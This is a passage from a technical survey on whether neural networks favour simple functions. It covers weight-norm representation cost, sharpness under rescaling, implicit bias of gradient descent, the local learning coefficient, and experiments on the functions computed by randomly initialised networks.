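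Even where the derivation applies, it concerns random draws of weights, not training. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether weight space favours short programs in general and what that would mean for practical training. The closest result they cite, a 2024 theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues, shows that the functions a narrow network can compute take up disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space. A narrow network can encode a small circuit, but it isn't the same as a short program.

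Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, take a different route. They design a complexity score for the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, that is guaranteed to track program length. (Musat proves a related equivalence for the size of the weights.) Their starting point is a two-part code, which adds the length of the model to the length of the data labels given the model, much as Marty and colleagues do:

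−log₂ (prior probability of the model) − log₂ (probability the model gives to the labels)

The prior can be chosen freely, and it determines which models count as simple. Shaw and colleagues look for a prior under which the shortest total code length for any dataset is at most a constant longer than under any other two-part code. They compile a Turing machine interpreter into transformer weights and store the machine's program in adjustable tokens placed before the input. A program of l bits gets a prior probability of 2^(−l), and any weights that don't encode a program in this way get zero. As the number of layers and the length of the input window grow, the network can run longer programs with more memory, and the shortest total approaches the one that Kolmogorov complexity would give.

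The construction proves that such a score exists, but not that ordinary training favours weights that score well on it. Shaw and colleagues also note that the guarantee holds only up to a constant and in the limit of large models, and that it concerns the best possible weights, which training may not reach.

They then built a version of the score that gradient descent can optimize and tried it on an algorithmic task. Shaw and colleagues had constructed a solution by hand that compressed and generalized well, and the score favoured it. But standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find simple solutions like this one, even though the training objective favoured them. This result comes from a single task.

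## Complexity of weights against complexity of functions

Nothing in ordinary training measures program length, but training often does control the size of the weights. Weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Whether small weights mean a simple function is hard to say even for the one-unit network from the first section, written here as

f(x) = v · max(0, w · x)

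The weights v = 1, w = 1 and v = 10, w = 0.1 give the same function, but their squares add up to 2 and 100.01. This is an example of the rescaling symmetry: in any ReLU network, multiplying the weights going into a hidden unit by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out of it by the same number doesn't change any output.

### Sharpness under rescaling

A minimum is a weight setting where the loss is lower than at its neighbours, and it is flat if the loss barely changes when the weights move slightly. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces one argument for preferring flat minima to work from the 1990s. The argument is based on description length. Weights at a flat minimum can be rounded with little effect on the loss, and rounded weights take fewer bits to write down.

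Rescaling also changes sharpness. Suppose the one-unit network has a single training example, with input 1 and target 1, and the loss is ½(vw − 1)². Both weight settings fit the example perfectly. At a perfect fit, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction is v² + w², which is again 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss from 0 to about 0.011 at the first setting and to about 0.5 at the second.

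Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) prove in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that if the loss has some curvature at a minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling the weights can produce another minimum that computes the same function and has arbitrarily high curvature. In deeper networks, rescaling can make the loss curve sharply in many directions at once. So if one network generalizes better than another and is also flatter, rescaling can make it the sharper of the two without changing its predictions.

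Defining flatness by volume does not help. One such definition measures the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within a small amount of its lowest value. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with no all-zero layer, so the definition makes all these minima equally flat. In the one-unit example, the region is a band around the curve vw = 1 that gets thinner as v grows but still has infinite area.

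None of this shows that training produces the badly scaled copies. Dinh and colleagues note that minima that generalize well in practice tend to be flatter. In the one-unit example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps v² − w² constant, because v · dv/dt and w · dw/dt are equal. A run that starts at (0.1, 0.1) therefore ends at (1, 1), and a run can end at (10, 0.1) only if it started with v² − w² = 99.99. The theorem rules out sharpness as a property of the learned function, but sharpness could still carry information about networks trained with one particular recipe. Correlation studies can test whether it does.

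Several measures avoid the rescaling problem. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) defines a flatness score for a chosen layer and proves that rescaling whole layers or single units leaves it unchanged. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* argues for more caution about such repairs, because some still fail when units are rescaled one by one. The path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output and sums the products, is 1 for both of the networks above. But a measure can be invariant under rescaling and still not depend on the function alone. Two hidden units that each have v = 1 and w = ½ add up to the same function, but their path norm is ¼ + ¼ = ½.

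Dinh and colleagues also conclude, more broadly, that a claim about flatness means little unless it specifies the parameterization, the way in which numbers represent functions. For example, engineers often use weight normalization, which stores a weight vector as a length and a second vector that gives its direction. The second vector's own length has no effect on the network's function, but changing it makes any minimum as sharp or as flat as one likes.

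### The smallest weights that compute a function

The natural repair is to ignore the weights a network happens to have and ask how small they could be. The representation cost of a function f in a given architecture is

R(f) = the minimum of ‖θ‖² over all weight settings θ that compute f

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the one-unit network, v² + w² is never less than 2|vw|, and the two are equal when v and w have the same size. The function max(0, x) therefore costs 2, however badly scaled the network that computes it. Splitting the unit into several copies doesn't lower the cost either.

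Minimizing the loss plus a weight decay penalty on ‖θ‖² gives the same functions as minimizing the loss plus the same penalty on the representation cost R(f). So a preference among weights becomes a preference among functions, at least when training finds the best possible weights. This leaves open whether R(f) depends only on f.

It isn't, because the cost depends on the architecture. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, study two-layer convolutional networks with no activation function. The first layer slides a short list of K weights, called the kernel, along D input numbers, and the second layer takes a weighted sum of the results. For every K, these networks compute exactly the linear functions u₁x₁ + … + u_Dx_D. The costs are

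K = 1: R = 2√D · ‖u‖₂

K = D: R = 2 · ‖û‖₁

Here ‖u‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. The vector û is the Fourier transform of u, which rewrites the coefficients as a mixture of waves, and ‖û‖₁ adds up the sizes of the waves. Gunasekar and colleagues had proved the K = D formula in 2018. With four inputs, compare the function x₁ with 0.6 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄):

| Representation cost | x₁ | 0.6 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) |
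|---|---|---|
| Kernel of one weight | 4 | 4.8 |
| Kernel of four weights | 4 | 2.4 |

The function x₁, which reads one input, needs smaller weights than a function with equal coefficients when the kernel is short, but larger weights when the kernel is long. This is because, with a long kernel, the function with equal coefficients consists of a single wave, while x₁ needs all four. Both architectures can compute the same functions.

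Making a network larger doesn't always change representation cost. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that with a single input channel, adding output channels (running several kernels side by side) adds weights but leaves the cost unchanged for any kernel size. With several input channels, such as the colours of an image, the number of output channels can matter until there are enough of them.

Depth can change which of two functions has the lower representation cost. A linear network with L layers multiplies L weight matrices together, and its representation cost is L times the sum of σ^(2/L). The σ are the singular values of the product, the factors by which it stretches different directions. Compare a function that turns (x₁, x₂) into (4x₁, 0), with singular values 4 and 0, and one that returns both inputs unchanged, with singular values 1 and 1. With two layers the costs are 8 and 4. With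 ten layers they are about 13.2 and 20. As depth grows, the cost per layer approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank, so the size of the 4 matters less and less. In *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022), Arthur Jacot extended this to networks with ReLU-like activations by proving that the cost per layer approaches a notion of rank for nonlinear functions, roughly the number of dimensions the function needs to carry from input to output.

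Even with the architecture fixed, there is a choice about which weights to count. Each hidden unit usually has a bias, a constant added to its input, and practitioners disagree about whether weight decay should apply to biases. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, study networks with one input and one hidden layer of any width:

f(x) = Σ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ)

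They add a straight-line term that costs nothing, and they count half the squared norm. Their cost formula, together with the one that Savarese and colleagues proved in 2019 for free biases, gives

biases free: R = ∫ |f″(x)| dx

biases penalized: R = ∫ √(1 + x²) · |f″(x)| dx

The second derivative f″ of a piecewise linear function is concentrated at its kinks. When biases are not penalized, each kink adds the size of its slope change to the function's complexity. When biases are penalized, that amount is multiplied by √(1 + x²), where x is the kink's position, so kinks farther from zero add more. The function 2 · max(0, x) has complexity 2 either way. The function max(0, x − 3) has complexity 1 without the bias penalty and about 3.16 with it, so penalizing biases reverses which of the two functions is simpler.

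Whether biases are penalized also affects how many kinks the lowest-penalty function has. Suppose a function must change its slope by 1 somewhere between two data points. One kink of size 1 at x = 2 joins the same two straight lines as two kinks of size ½ at x = 1 and x = 3. With free biases, both options have a penalty of 1. With penalized biases, each kink's size is multiplied by √(1 + x²), which curves upward, so the single kink has a penalty of 2.24 and the pair has a penalty of 2.29. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with penalized biases, the lowest-penalty function through n data points is unique and has at most n − 1 kinks, and that under some conditions on the data no function through the points has fewer kinks than it does. With free biases, some datasets have lowest-penalty functions with infinitely many kinks.

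They argue that the version with penalized biases describes training better, since gradient updates apply to biases and other weights alike. That seems reasonable, but the argument is about training, and nothing about the functions themselves favours either formula.

### Weight norm and program length

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of programming language affects Kolmogorov complexity. Musat proves a similar result for weight norms, showing that in one family of networks the representation cost converges to a function of Kolmogorov complexity.

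The networks are looped transformers. They apply one block of layers over and over, and at each step they add one more position of working memory, so they can run any program. Their weights have constant precision, which means that every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ and none exceeds a fixed maximum. For every function f that such a network can compute and that gives an answer on every input,

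min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f) as K(f) → ∞

The minimum is over all networks in the family that compute f. ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power p, so p = 2 gives the squared norm. The theorem holds for every p ≥ 1. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

The proof depends on the weights having finite precision. Each nonzero weight has size at least δ and so adds at least δᵖ to ‖θ‖ₚᵖ, which means ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ is at least the number of nonzero weights. The theorem is about how much information a network can store in the positions of its nonzero weights. Musat proves it with two translations.

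A program can describe a network with N nonzero weights by recording the position and value of each one. Once the units with no incoming weights are deleted, at most about N units remain, so each position takes about log₂ N bits. The values add bits in proportion to the norm, and the code that simulates a transformer has a fixed length. The function therefore has a program of about N · log₂ N bits, so a network with a small weight norm can't compute a function whose shortest program is long.

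Turning a program into weights is harder. Musat encodes an n-bit program in the positions of the nonzero entries in a large square grid of weights, where nearly all entries are 0 and the rest are δ. There are enough possible patterns for each nonzero entry to encode almost log₂ n bits. A small circuit with one counter for the row and one for the column reads the grid entry by entry and copies the program into working memory. A fixed set of additional weights then simulates a universal Turing machine, which runs the program. The grid needs about n / log₂ n nonzero weights, and the rest of the network adds a negligible number when n is large enough.

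Musat's construction approaches the theorem's limit slowly. For a program of a million bits, n / log₂ n is about 50,000, but the construction's formula gives about 376,000 nonzero weights for the grid alone, more than seven times as many. At a trillion bits the construction still needs a little over twice n / log₂ n. A cleverer construction might converge faster, but the theorem gives no precise result for functions of moderate size. It is also weaker than the invariance theorem, because the difference can keep growing even as the ratio approaches 1. The theorem therefore orders two functions only when both are very complex and one has a program longer by some fixed percentage.

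Musat also derives a consequence for weight decay. If its strength suits the difficulty of the task, the weights that minimize the penalized training loss compress the data about as well, in the limit, as the best two-part code. This concerns the best possible weights, and Musat states plainly that the paper does not discuss whether training finds them. (The paper is a preprint, and Musat reports using language models extensively to construct the proofs, with checks by hand.)

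As far as Musat could tell, the match between the smallest norm and the shortest program doesn't extend to random weights. Suppose all weights are drawn independently from one distribution and the network grows. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small norms almost never occur. If it stays finite, almost every network never produces any output. The match therefore doesn't support the random-weights claim, though Musat leaves open whether random networks with large norms favour short programs in some other way.

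Most networks in use have no loop of this kind, and their smallest norm seems to track circuit size instead. According to Musat, Jacot proved in 2025 that the smallest weight norm of a residual network approximating a real-valued function has upper and lower bounds in terms of the size of the smallest binary circuit that approximates it. Because a program can repeat a step by looping, a program of fixed length can compute the parity of any number of bits, whereas a circuit needs more gates for every bit added. Representation cost can thus correspond to a reasonable complexity measure in each of two architectures and still rank the simplicity of functions differently.

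### Training that passes over the cheapest function

Gradient descent might drift toward functions with low representation cost even without weight decay, and a theorem about classification gives this some support. Lyu and Li (2020) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) studied networks whose output scales by a fixed power when all the weights scale together, which includes ReLU networks without biases. Once such a network classifies its training data well enough, training in very small steps pushes the weights toward a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximum margin. The margin is the lowest score any training example gets on its correct side, after dividing out the size of the weights. Maximizing it is the same as finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1.

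A network can satisfy the first-order conditions for the maximum margin without reaching it. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines when training does reach it. The networks studied have one hidden layer of Leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a small positive constant where a ReLU would return 0. The training examples belong to two classes that a linear boundary can separate. If the data are also symmetric, so that for every example x the set includes −x with the opposite label, the maximum-margin network computes a linear function. Training from very small random weights reaches this network with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), where m is the number of hidden units. The network has both the smallest weight norm for its margin and the simplest shape.

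Lyu and colleagues then break the agreement by adding three examples, all with the same label. One lies far out, at right angles to the best straight boundary. The other two lie close to that boundary, on the same side of it and far apart. With ten hidden units, training then ends at a single Leaky ReLU unit with probability of at least 99.9%. Its decision boundary is straight, but its margin is not the largest possible, because a network with a bent boundary can do better on the two close examples. They prove that three such points exist for any separable dataset.

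In this case, training produces the function most people would call simpler, even though its weights have a larger norm than those of a more complicated alternative. The theorem supports simplicity bias if "simple" means a straight boundary and counts against it if "simple" means a small norm.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give an even starker example. The network is linear, with at least two layers, and it has to learn a 2-by-2 matrix from three of its entries:

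top row: ?, 1

bottom row: 1, 0

Whatever the value z of the missing entry, every matrix that fits has determinant −1, so its rank is 2. If z = 0, both singular values are 1, and the matrix is the smallest that fits by all the standard norms built from singular values. If z = 100, the singular values are about 100 and 0.01. This matrix is much larger but almost rank 1, because it nearly flattens everything onto a line. For two layers, the representation cost is 4 when z = 0 and about 200 when z = 100.

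With very small steps and a suitably balanced start, the determinant of the network's matrix never changes sign during training. Random starting weights make it positive half the time. In those runs the network can approach an exact fit but never reach one, because every exact fit has a negative determinant. The determinant stays positive only if z times the bottom-right entry exceeds the product of the two entries that are approaching 1. The bottom-right entry is approaching 0, so z has to grow without limit. When the loss has fallen to 0.0001, z is above 70.

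Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity, while its effective rank falls toward its minimum of 1. Effective rank is a smooth version of rank based on how evenly the singular values are spread. Razin and Cohen conclude that it may be more useful to think of training these networks as minimizing rank. In small experiments from 2020, they also found that gradient descent tended toward low rank in a class of nonlinear networks that correspond to higher-dimensional arrays.

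The theorem doesn't cover the half of the runs that start with a negative determinant, and if the observed 0 is replaced by another number, the guaranteed growth has a finite limit that shrinks as the number moves away from 0. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute, for every norm at once, the general claim that training picks the fitting function with the smallest norm. Rank is also a complexity measure, so the network in this example prefers simple functions by one measure while moving as far as possible from simplicity by the others.

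### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, keeps the idea that flat regions matter and changes how to measure them. Start from a trained network's weights and consider all nearby weight settings whose loss, on unlimited data, is within ε of its own. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and a lower λ counts as simpler. If λ is 1, a tolerance 100 times tighter leaves a region 100 times smaller. If λ is ½, the region becomes only 10 times smaller.

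In a model where every weight has its own effect on the output, λ is half the number of weights. Redundant weights lower it. The one-unit network has two weights, but moving along the curve vw = 1 doesn't change the function, so λ is ½ instead of 1, both at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1). Rescaling narrows the region by some factor, which changes c but not the exponent λ. Any smooth and reversible change of coordinates also leaves λ the same, so the argument of Dinh and colleagues doesn't apply to λ.

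The coefficient λ helps determine which weights a Bayesian learner favours. The learner starts with a distribution over possible weights and updates it according to how well they explain the data. With n examples, it favours regions where n · (loss) + λ · log n is low. Among regions that fit equally well, it favours the one with the lowest λ, and the expected extra loss on new data is about λ/n. Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling, so applying this to ordinary training requires an assumption much like the volume hypothesis.

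A common objection is that λ belongs to a function in an architecture, and the same function can score differently in another. Two inputs are enough to show this. Take independent inputs of equal variance, squared error as the loss, and three networks that can all compute every linear function of x₁ and x₂. The lowest λ for two of those functions is:

| Network | Always return 0 | Return x₁ |
|---|---|---|
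| w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) | ½ | 1 |
| x₁ + v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) | 1 | ½ |

In the middle network, setting v to 0 gives the zero function whatever w₁ and w₂ are, so a large region of weights computes it. The last network adds a fixed connection from x₁ to the output, which gives that advantage to the function x₁ instead. The two functions tie in the first network, the zero function scores as simpler in the middle one, and x₁ scores as simpler in the last. The same function can even have different scores within one network. In the middle one, the zero function has λ = ½ at v = 0, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, but λ = 1 at v = 1, w₁ = w₂ = 0.

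Defenders of the theory can reply that λ should depend on the architecture, because two architectures trained on the same data generalize differently and a quantity that predicts generalization has to reflect that. On this view, λ measures how tightly a particular network's weights must be constrained to compute a function, so its value can differ between networks that compute the same function.

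The reply works for predicting what one architecture will learn. It is less useful for explaining why networks do well on real problems, because that requires functions with low λ to be simple in some sense that the architecture doesn't define. A designer who knows the right answer could always build it into the architecture, as in the last row of the table with x₁, and the right answer would then count as simple under λ. Whether the architectures people use assign low λ to functions with short programs or low sensitivity is an empirical question.

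## What networks with random weights compute

Researchers can test the random-weights claim directly by repeatedly giving an architecture random weights and scoring the complexity of each function it computes. If the inputs are short, they can run each network on every possible input, so the list of outputs identifies the function exactly. They estimate each function's probability as the share of weight draws that produced it, then plot that probability against the function's complexity score.

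The procedure uses no training data, loss or gradient descent, so any preference it reveals must come from the architecture and the distribution of the weights. However, it can detect only fairly probable functions. A function that appears once in 100 million draws gets an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸, but its true probability may be many orders of magnitude lower. Researchers therefore usually drop functions that appear only once.

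### Seven-bit functions and five measures

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran this test in 2018 on their ReLU network with seven input bits. They drew the weights from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths, and the choice made little difference. When they ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the function at rank r had a probability of about

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln N), with N = 2¹²⁸

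Since ln N is about 89, the most frequent function should appear in about 1.1% of draws and the hundredth in about 0.011%. If the formula holds for all N functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Even ten billion draws cover only the first ten of those orders, so applying the formula to the rest is extrapolation.

All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. A function's 128 outputs form a string, which is split into words, each the shortest stretch that hasn't appeared earlier. The score is log₂ 128 = 7 times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, except that a constant string scores 7. For example, the first-bit rule gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. This string splits into three words (0, then 0…01, then the remaining 1s), so it scores 21.

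Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated the plot with four other measures: output entropy, the size of a minimized OR-of-ANDs formula, and two measures based on changing input bits. "Generalization complexity" adds the share of one-bit changes that alter the output to the share of two-bit changes that do. The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs for which at least one single-bit change alters the output. They claim the result is robust because simple functions were more probable by every measure. In a four-layer convolutional network (the standard design for images) that labelled 1,000 photographs, the more probable labellings also had lower critical sample ratios.

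The measures nevertheless disagree about particular seven-bit functions:

| | AND | First bit | Parity | Typical random table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 17.5 | 21 | 91 | about 140 |
| Output entropy (bits) | 0.07 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Generalization complexity | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1 | about 1 |
| Critical sample ratio | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The first-bit rule has the highest possible critical sample ratio, because flipping the first bit changes the output for every input. Parity ties with a random truth table on generalization complexity, since every one-bit change alters parity and no two-bit change does. Lempel-Ziv complexity is the only measure in the table by which parity is clearly simpler than a random truth table, because long stretches of parity's output list repeat earlier ones. Parity has the largest formula size possible for a seven-bit rule, 64 terms.

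Correlations among the five measures depend on which functions are sampled. This sample consists of functions that random ReLU networks often produce, which probably do not include parity.

### Why low entropy makes the measures agree

A theorem by Mingard and colleagues helps explain why the measures agree on random networks. If a perceptron has n inputs of 0 or 1, no bias, and weights drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero, then the number of input strings for which it returns 1 is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

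An example with two input bits shows how the proof works. Suppose the weights have sizes 1 and 2, and their signs are random. With weights (+1, +2), the weighted sum is positive for three of the four inputs. With (−1, +2) it is positive for two, with (+1, −2) for one, and with (−1, −2) for none. The four sign combinations are equally likely, and each gives a different count. Mingard and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of bits and any sizes of the weights, apart from ties that have probability zero.

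With seven bits, the perceptron therefore returns 0 on every input with probability 1/128, whereas a table of 128 coin tosses would do so with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. But a typical draw doesn't have especially low entropy. The average is about 0.72 bits, and in about 40% of draws the share of 1s is between 30% and 70%, which means an entropy of at least 0.88 bits. The theorem thus strongly supports the claim that individual low-entropy functions are probable, but gives less support to the claim that typical draws have low entropy.

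Low entropy limits several other complexity measures. Mingard and colleagues bound formula size using the number of 1s in a function's truth table, which is uniformly distributed for their random perceptrons. For seven-bit inputs, their result implies that at least 11% of random perceptrons have a formula with fewer than 100 operations. They estimate the share among random truth tables as 2^(k − 128) for k operations, or about four in a billion for k = 100. A string with few 1s also splits into few Lempel-Ziv words and has a low critical sample ratio.

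The converse fails because a balanced function can be very simple, like the first-bit rule. Mingard and colleagues found that the seven most probable functions with 64 ones were the seven rules that return a single input bit. So the perceptron also prefers simple functions among those with equal entropy, but this second preference depends on the shape of the weight distribution. With five input bits, a single-bit rule is about three times as likely as the average balanced function the perceptron can compute when the weights are uniformly distributed, and about ten times as likely when they are Gaussian.

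The preference for low entropy also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If the bits are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of the perceptron's weighted sum, so exactly half of the outputs are 1 in every draw and the preference disappears. Mingard and colleagues regard this as a special case, because adding hidden layers or a large enough bias restores the preference.

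They also prove that, in very wide ReLU networks without biases, adding a layer never raises the average entropy and usually lowers it. With many layers, the network almost always returns 0 for every input or 1 for every input. By most measures, this is an extreme simplicity bias, but it favors functions that ignore their input.

Almost any set of complexity measures will agree on a sample full of nearly constant functions. This accounts for some but not all of the robustness that Valle Pérez and colleagues report. When they trained networks on functions with an entropy of exactly 1, the networks still generalized better on those with lower Lempel-Ziv complexity.

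### How many bits it takes to change the answer

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, prove a result about sensitivity for wide ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and biases. They take an input of n bits and ask how many bits someone must flip to change the network's answer. For large n, the nearest input with a different answer is, on average, at least

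√(n / (2π ln n))

flips away. With 1,000 bits, that is about 4.8. If someone flips randomly chosen bits one after another, the number needed to change the answer grows in proportion to n. For a random table on many bits, the corresponding averages are one flip and two flips.

A rough calculation gives the size of the second number. Let Q be the variance of the network's output before it becomes a 0 or a 1. Flipping one input bit changes the output by a random amount with a variance of at most about 4Q/n. If the changes were independent, the variance of the total change after h flips would be 4Qh/n, which reaches Q after n/4 flips. The output is then likely to have changed sign. In simulations with two hidden layers, De Palma and colleagues found that changing the sign took about n/3 flips, or about 330 for 1,000 bits.

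De Palma and colleagues conclude that random networks compute parity with a probability that is exponentially small in n, because flipping any one input bit changes the parity. Parity has a short program, so these networks don't favour every function with a short program. The networks favour functions whose output rarely changes when the input changes, and De Palma and colleagues say that many compressible functions are unlikely to appear. This agrees with the results for RNA shapes and time series in which simple outputs were rare.

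*Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) extends the approach to networks whose units communicate in pulses. It uses a theorem that links two complexity measures. If flipping each input bit with probability ν changes a function's output with probability δ, then at most 3δ of the function's Fourier weight (the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients) lies on products of more than 1/ν bits. For example, if flipping each bit with probability 1% changes the output 2% of the time, at most 6% of the weight lies on products of more than 100 bits. The theorem holds for every Boolean function, so the two measures agree in this way however the functions were chosen.

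### Networks that lose the preference

Valle Pérez and colleagues had tested only ReLU networks. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment on networks of the same size, with inputs of −1 and +1 and 10,000 draws for each setting. With ReLUs, one function came up in more than 10% of the draws. With erf, a smooth S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and +1, the frequent functions disappeared as the weights grew, and no function appeared twice when the variance of the weights was 4.

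The size of the weights matters less with ReLUs than with erf, because doubling all the weights of a ReLU network without biases only scales its output, which leaves every 0-or-1 answer unchanged. With erf, larger weights push the units onto the flat ends of its S-shaped curve, where they behave more like switches.

Ten thousand draws make about 50 million pairs, so the absence of repeats shows only that two random draws rarely give the same function. A weaker preference for simple functions could still be present. To settle the matter, Yang and Salman worked out which functions a very wide network computes. Before the cut-off that turns the output into one of two values, a random network of this kind equals

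f(x) = Σ √μₖ · g · (a product of k input bits)

The sum runs over all 128 products of the seven bits, including the empty product, which is a constant. Each product has its own independent random number g from the standard normal distribution, while μₖ depends only on the number of bits in the product. The architecture and the variances determine μₖ. If μ₀ is much larger than the others, a typical network is nearly constant.

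For the ReLU network with weight and bias variances of 2, the constant term accounts for more than 80% of the variance of f, which fits the finding that a single function dominated the sample. For erf networks without biases, μₖ is 0 for every even k, and the linear terms dominate when the weights are small. With 32 layers and a weight variance of 4, all the odd μₖ are equal, and the network is equally likely to compute any of the 2⁶⁴ functions whose output flips when all the input bits flip. These include the first-bit rule and seven-bit parity, which are at opposite ends of the sensitivity scale but each have a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴. The network never computes AND, which is very simple by most measures, because AND doesn't return 1 on half its inputs, as all these functions do.

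Yang and Salman prove a weak general preference. For every fully connected network in the wide limit, μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ and so on, and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ and so on. The theorem allows the values to be equal, as in the 32-layer network, and doesn't compare even degrees with odd ones. It also compares individual products, and there are more products of middle degree than of low degree. When all the odd values are equal, products of three or five bits account for 87.5% (56/64) of the variance, while the linear terms account for about 11%.

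Mingard and colleagues replied that these settings lie deep in what theorists call the chaotic region, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. They expect this can happen with S-shaped activations but probably not with ReLUs. They thus defend the preference for simple functions in ReLU networks but concede that it isn't universal. Pakman and colleagues summarize later work that found that moving networks toward the chaotic region weakens simplicity bias and harms generalization, which may be one reason practitioners avoid such settings.

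### Which components raise or lower complexity

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues extended the method from bits to continuous inputs. They gave networks two inputs between −1 and 1 and recorded the output at every point of a 64-by-64 grid, which produces a small greyscale picture of the function. They scored each picture in three main ways. The Fourier measure breaks the picture into waves and takes the average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave:

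C_Fourier = Σ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|

where f̃(k) is the coefficient of the wave with frequency k. The polynomial measure has the same form but uses Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of polynomials of increasing order, in place of waves:

C_Chebyshev = Σ |cₙ| · ‖n‖ / Σ |cₙ|

where cₙ is the coefficient of the polynomial of order n. With two inputs, k and n are pairs of numbers, and ‖·‖ is the length of the pair. For the third score, Teney and colleagues round the outputs to ten levels and apply Lempel-Ziv compression to the resulting sequence:

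C_LZ = the number of entries in the compression dictionary

They then changed one component of the network at a time, with these results:

| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Width | Other activations, such as tanh, Gaussian and sine |
| Small weights or activations | Size of the biases | Large weights or activations |
| Layer normalization | | Depth |
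| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

Depth and large weights sharply raise the complexity of tanh, Gaussian and sine networks but hardly affect plain ReLU networks. Layer normalization removes the effect of weight size for every activation. Multiplying internal signals raises complexity even in ReLU networks. Nearly all the random ReLU networks had low complexity, with almost no variation. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces. Das and colleagues review research that found that typical ReLU networks use far fewer pieces than their architecture allows.

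Some entries in the table seem to conflict with Mingard and colleagues' finding that larger biases and more ReLU layers strengthen the preference for low entropy. The two groups measured different things. Entropy depends on the share of inputs with positive output, while the Fourier measure depends on how quickly the output varies across the square. Adding a constant to the output everywhere can completely change the entropy, but it changes only the constant Fourier component.

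Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It has one hidden layer of sine units, each with fixed input weights that give it one frequency. The adjustable parameters set the size and phase of each wave. When they are random, all frequencies are equally strong and a picture of the network's output looks like noise, whatever the size of the weights. Gradient descent can fit this network to its training points, but its predictions elsewhere are essentially random. It is a neural network by any ordinary definition, so not all neural networks prefer simple functions.

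In one test of transformers, researchers generated text from an untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For each of 1,000 draws of the weights, they gave the model one random token (a unit of text) and let it add 100 more, always choosing the most likely next token. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the model's activation function with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex. These results measure the complexity of the generated text, not of the whole function from contexts to next tokens.

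### Whether the measures would also agree on trained networks

The Fourier, polynomial and compression measures correlated closely, although Teney and colleagues note that they capture different notions of complexity. The researchers plotted these correlations only for random networks. In those networks, all the measures generally rose with the size of the weights, at different rates for different activations. Random ReLU networks hardly vary in complexity, so most of the spread in the plots must come from differences in activation, depth and weight size.

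A shared cause of this kind can produce a high correlation between measures that have little else in common. Suppose two measures each equal a common factor plus an independent term with variance 1. If the common factor has variance 9 across the sample, their correlation is 9/10, or 0.9. If it has variance 0.25, as it might among networks that share an architecture and fit the same data, the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they show why a high correlation across architectures is weak evidence that the measures agree on two trained networks with the same architecture.

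The measures disagree on a function whose output forms fine, regular stripes. The stripes have a high frequency, so they are complex by the Fourier measure, but they also repeat exactly and compress well. Random networks seldom compute such functions, but a network that has learned a rule such as parity or modular arithmetic, where the answer changes at every step in a regular pattern, may well compute one.

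Another reason to be cautious about the Fourier measure is that it is an average, so different pictures can have the same score. A picture whose waves are three parts frequency 1 and one part frequency 5 scores (3 · 1 + 1 · 5)/4 = 2, the same as a picture with only waves of frequency 2. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this problem but defend the average because the sizes of the waves in their random networks always had a single peak across frequencies. This may not be true of trained networks, since a network that learns a smooth trend and then memorizes noisy examples could well have two peaks.

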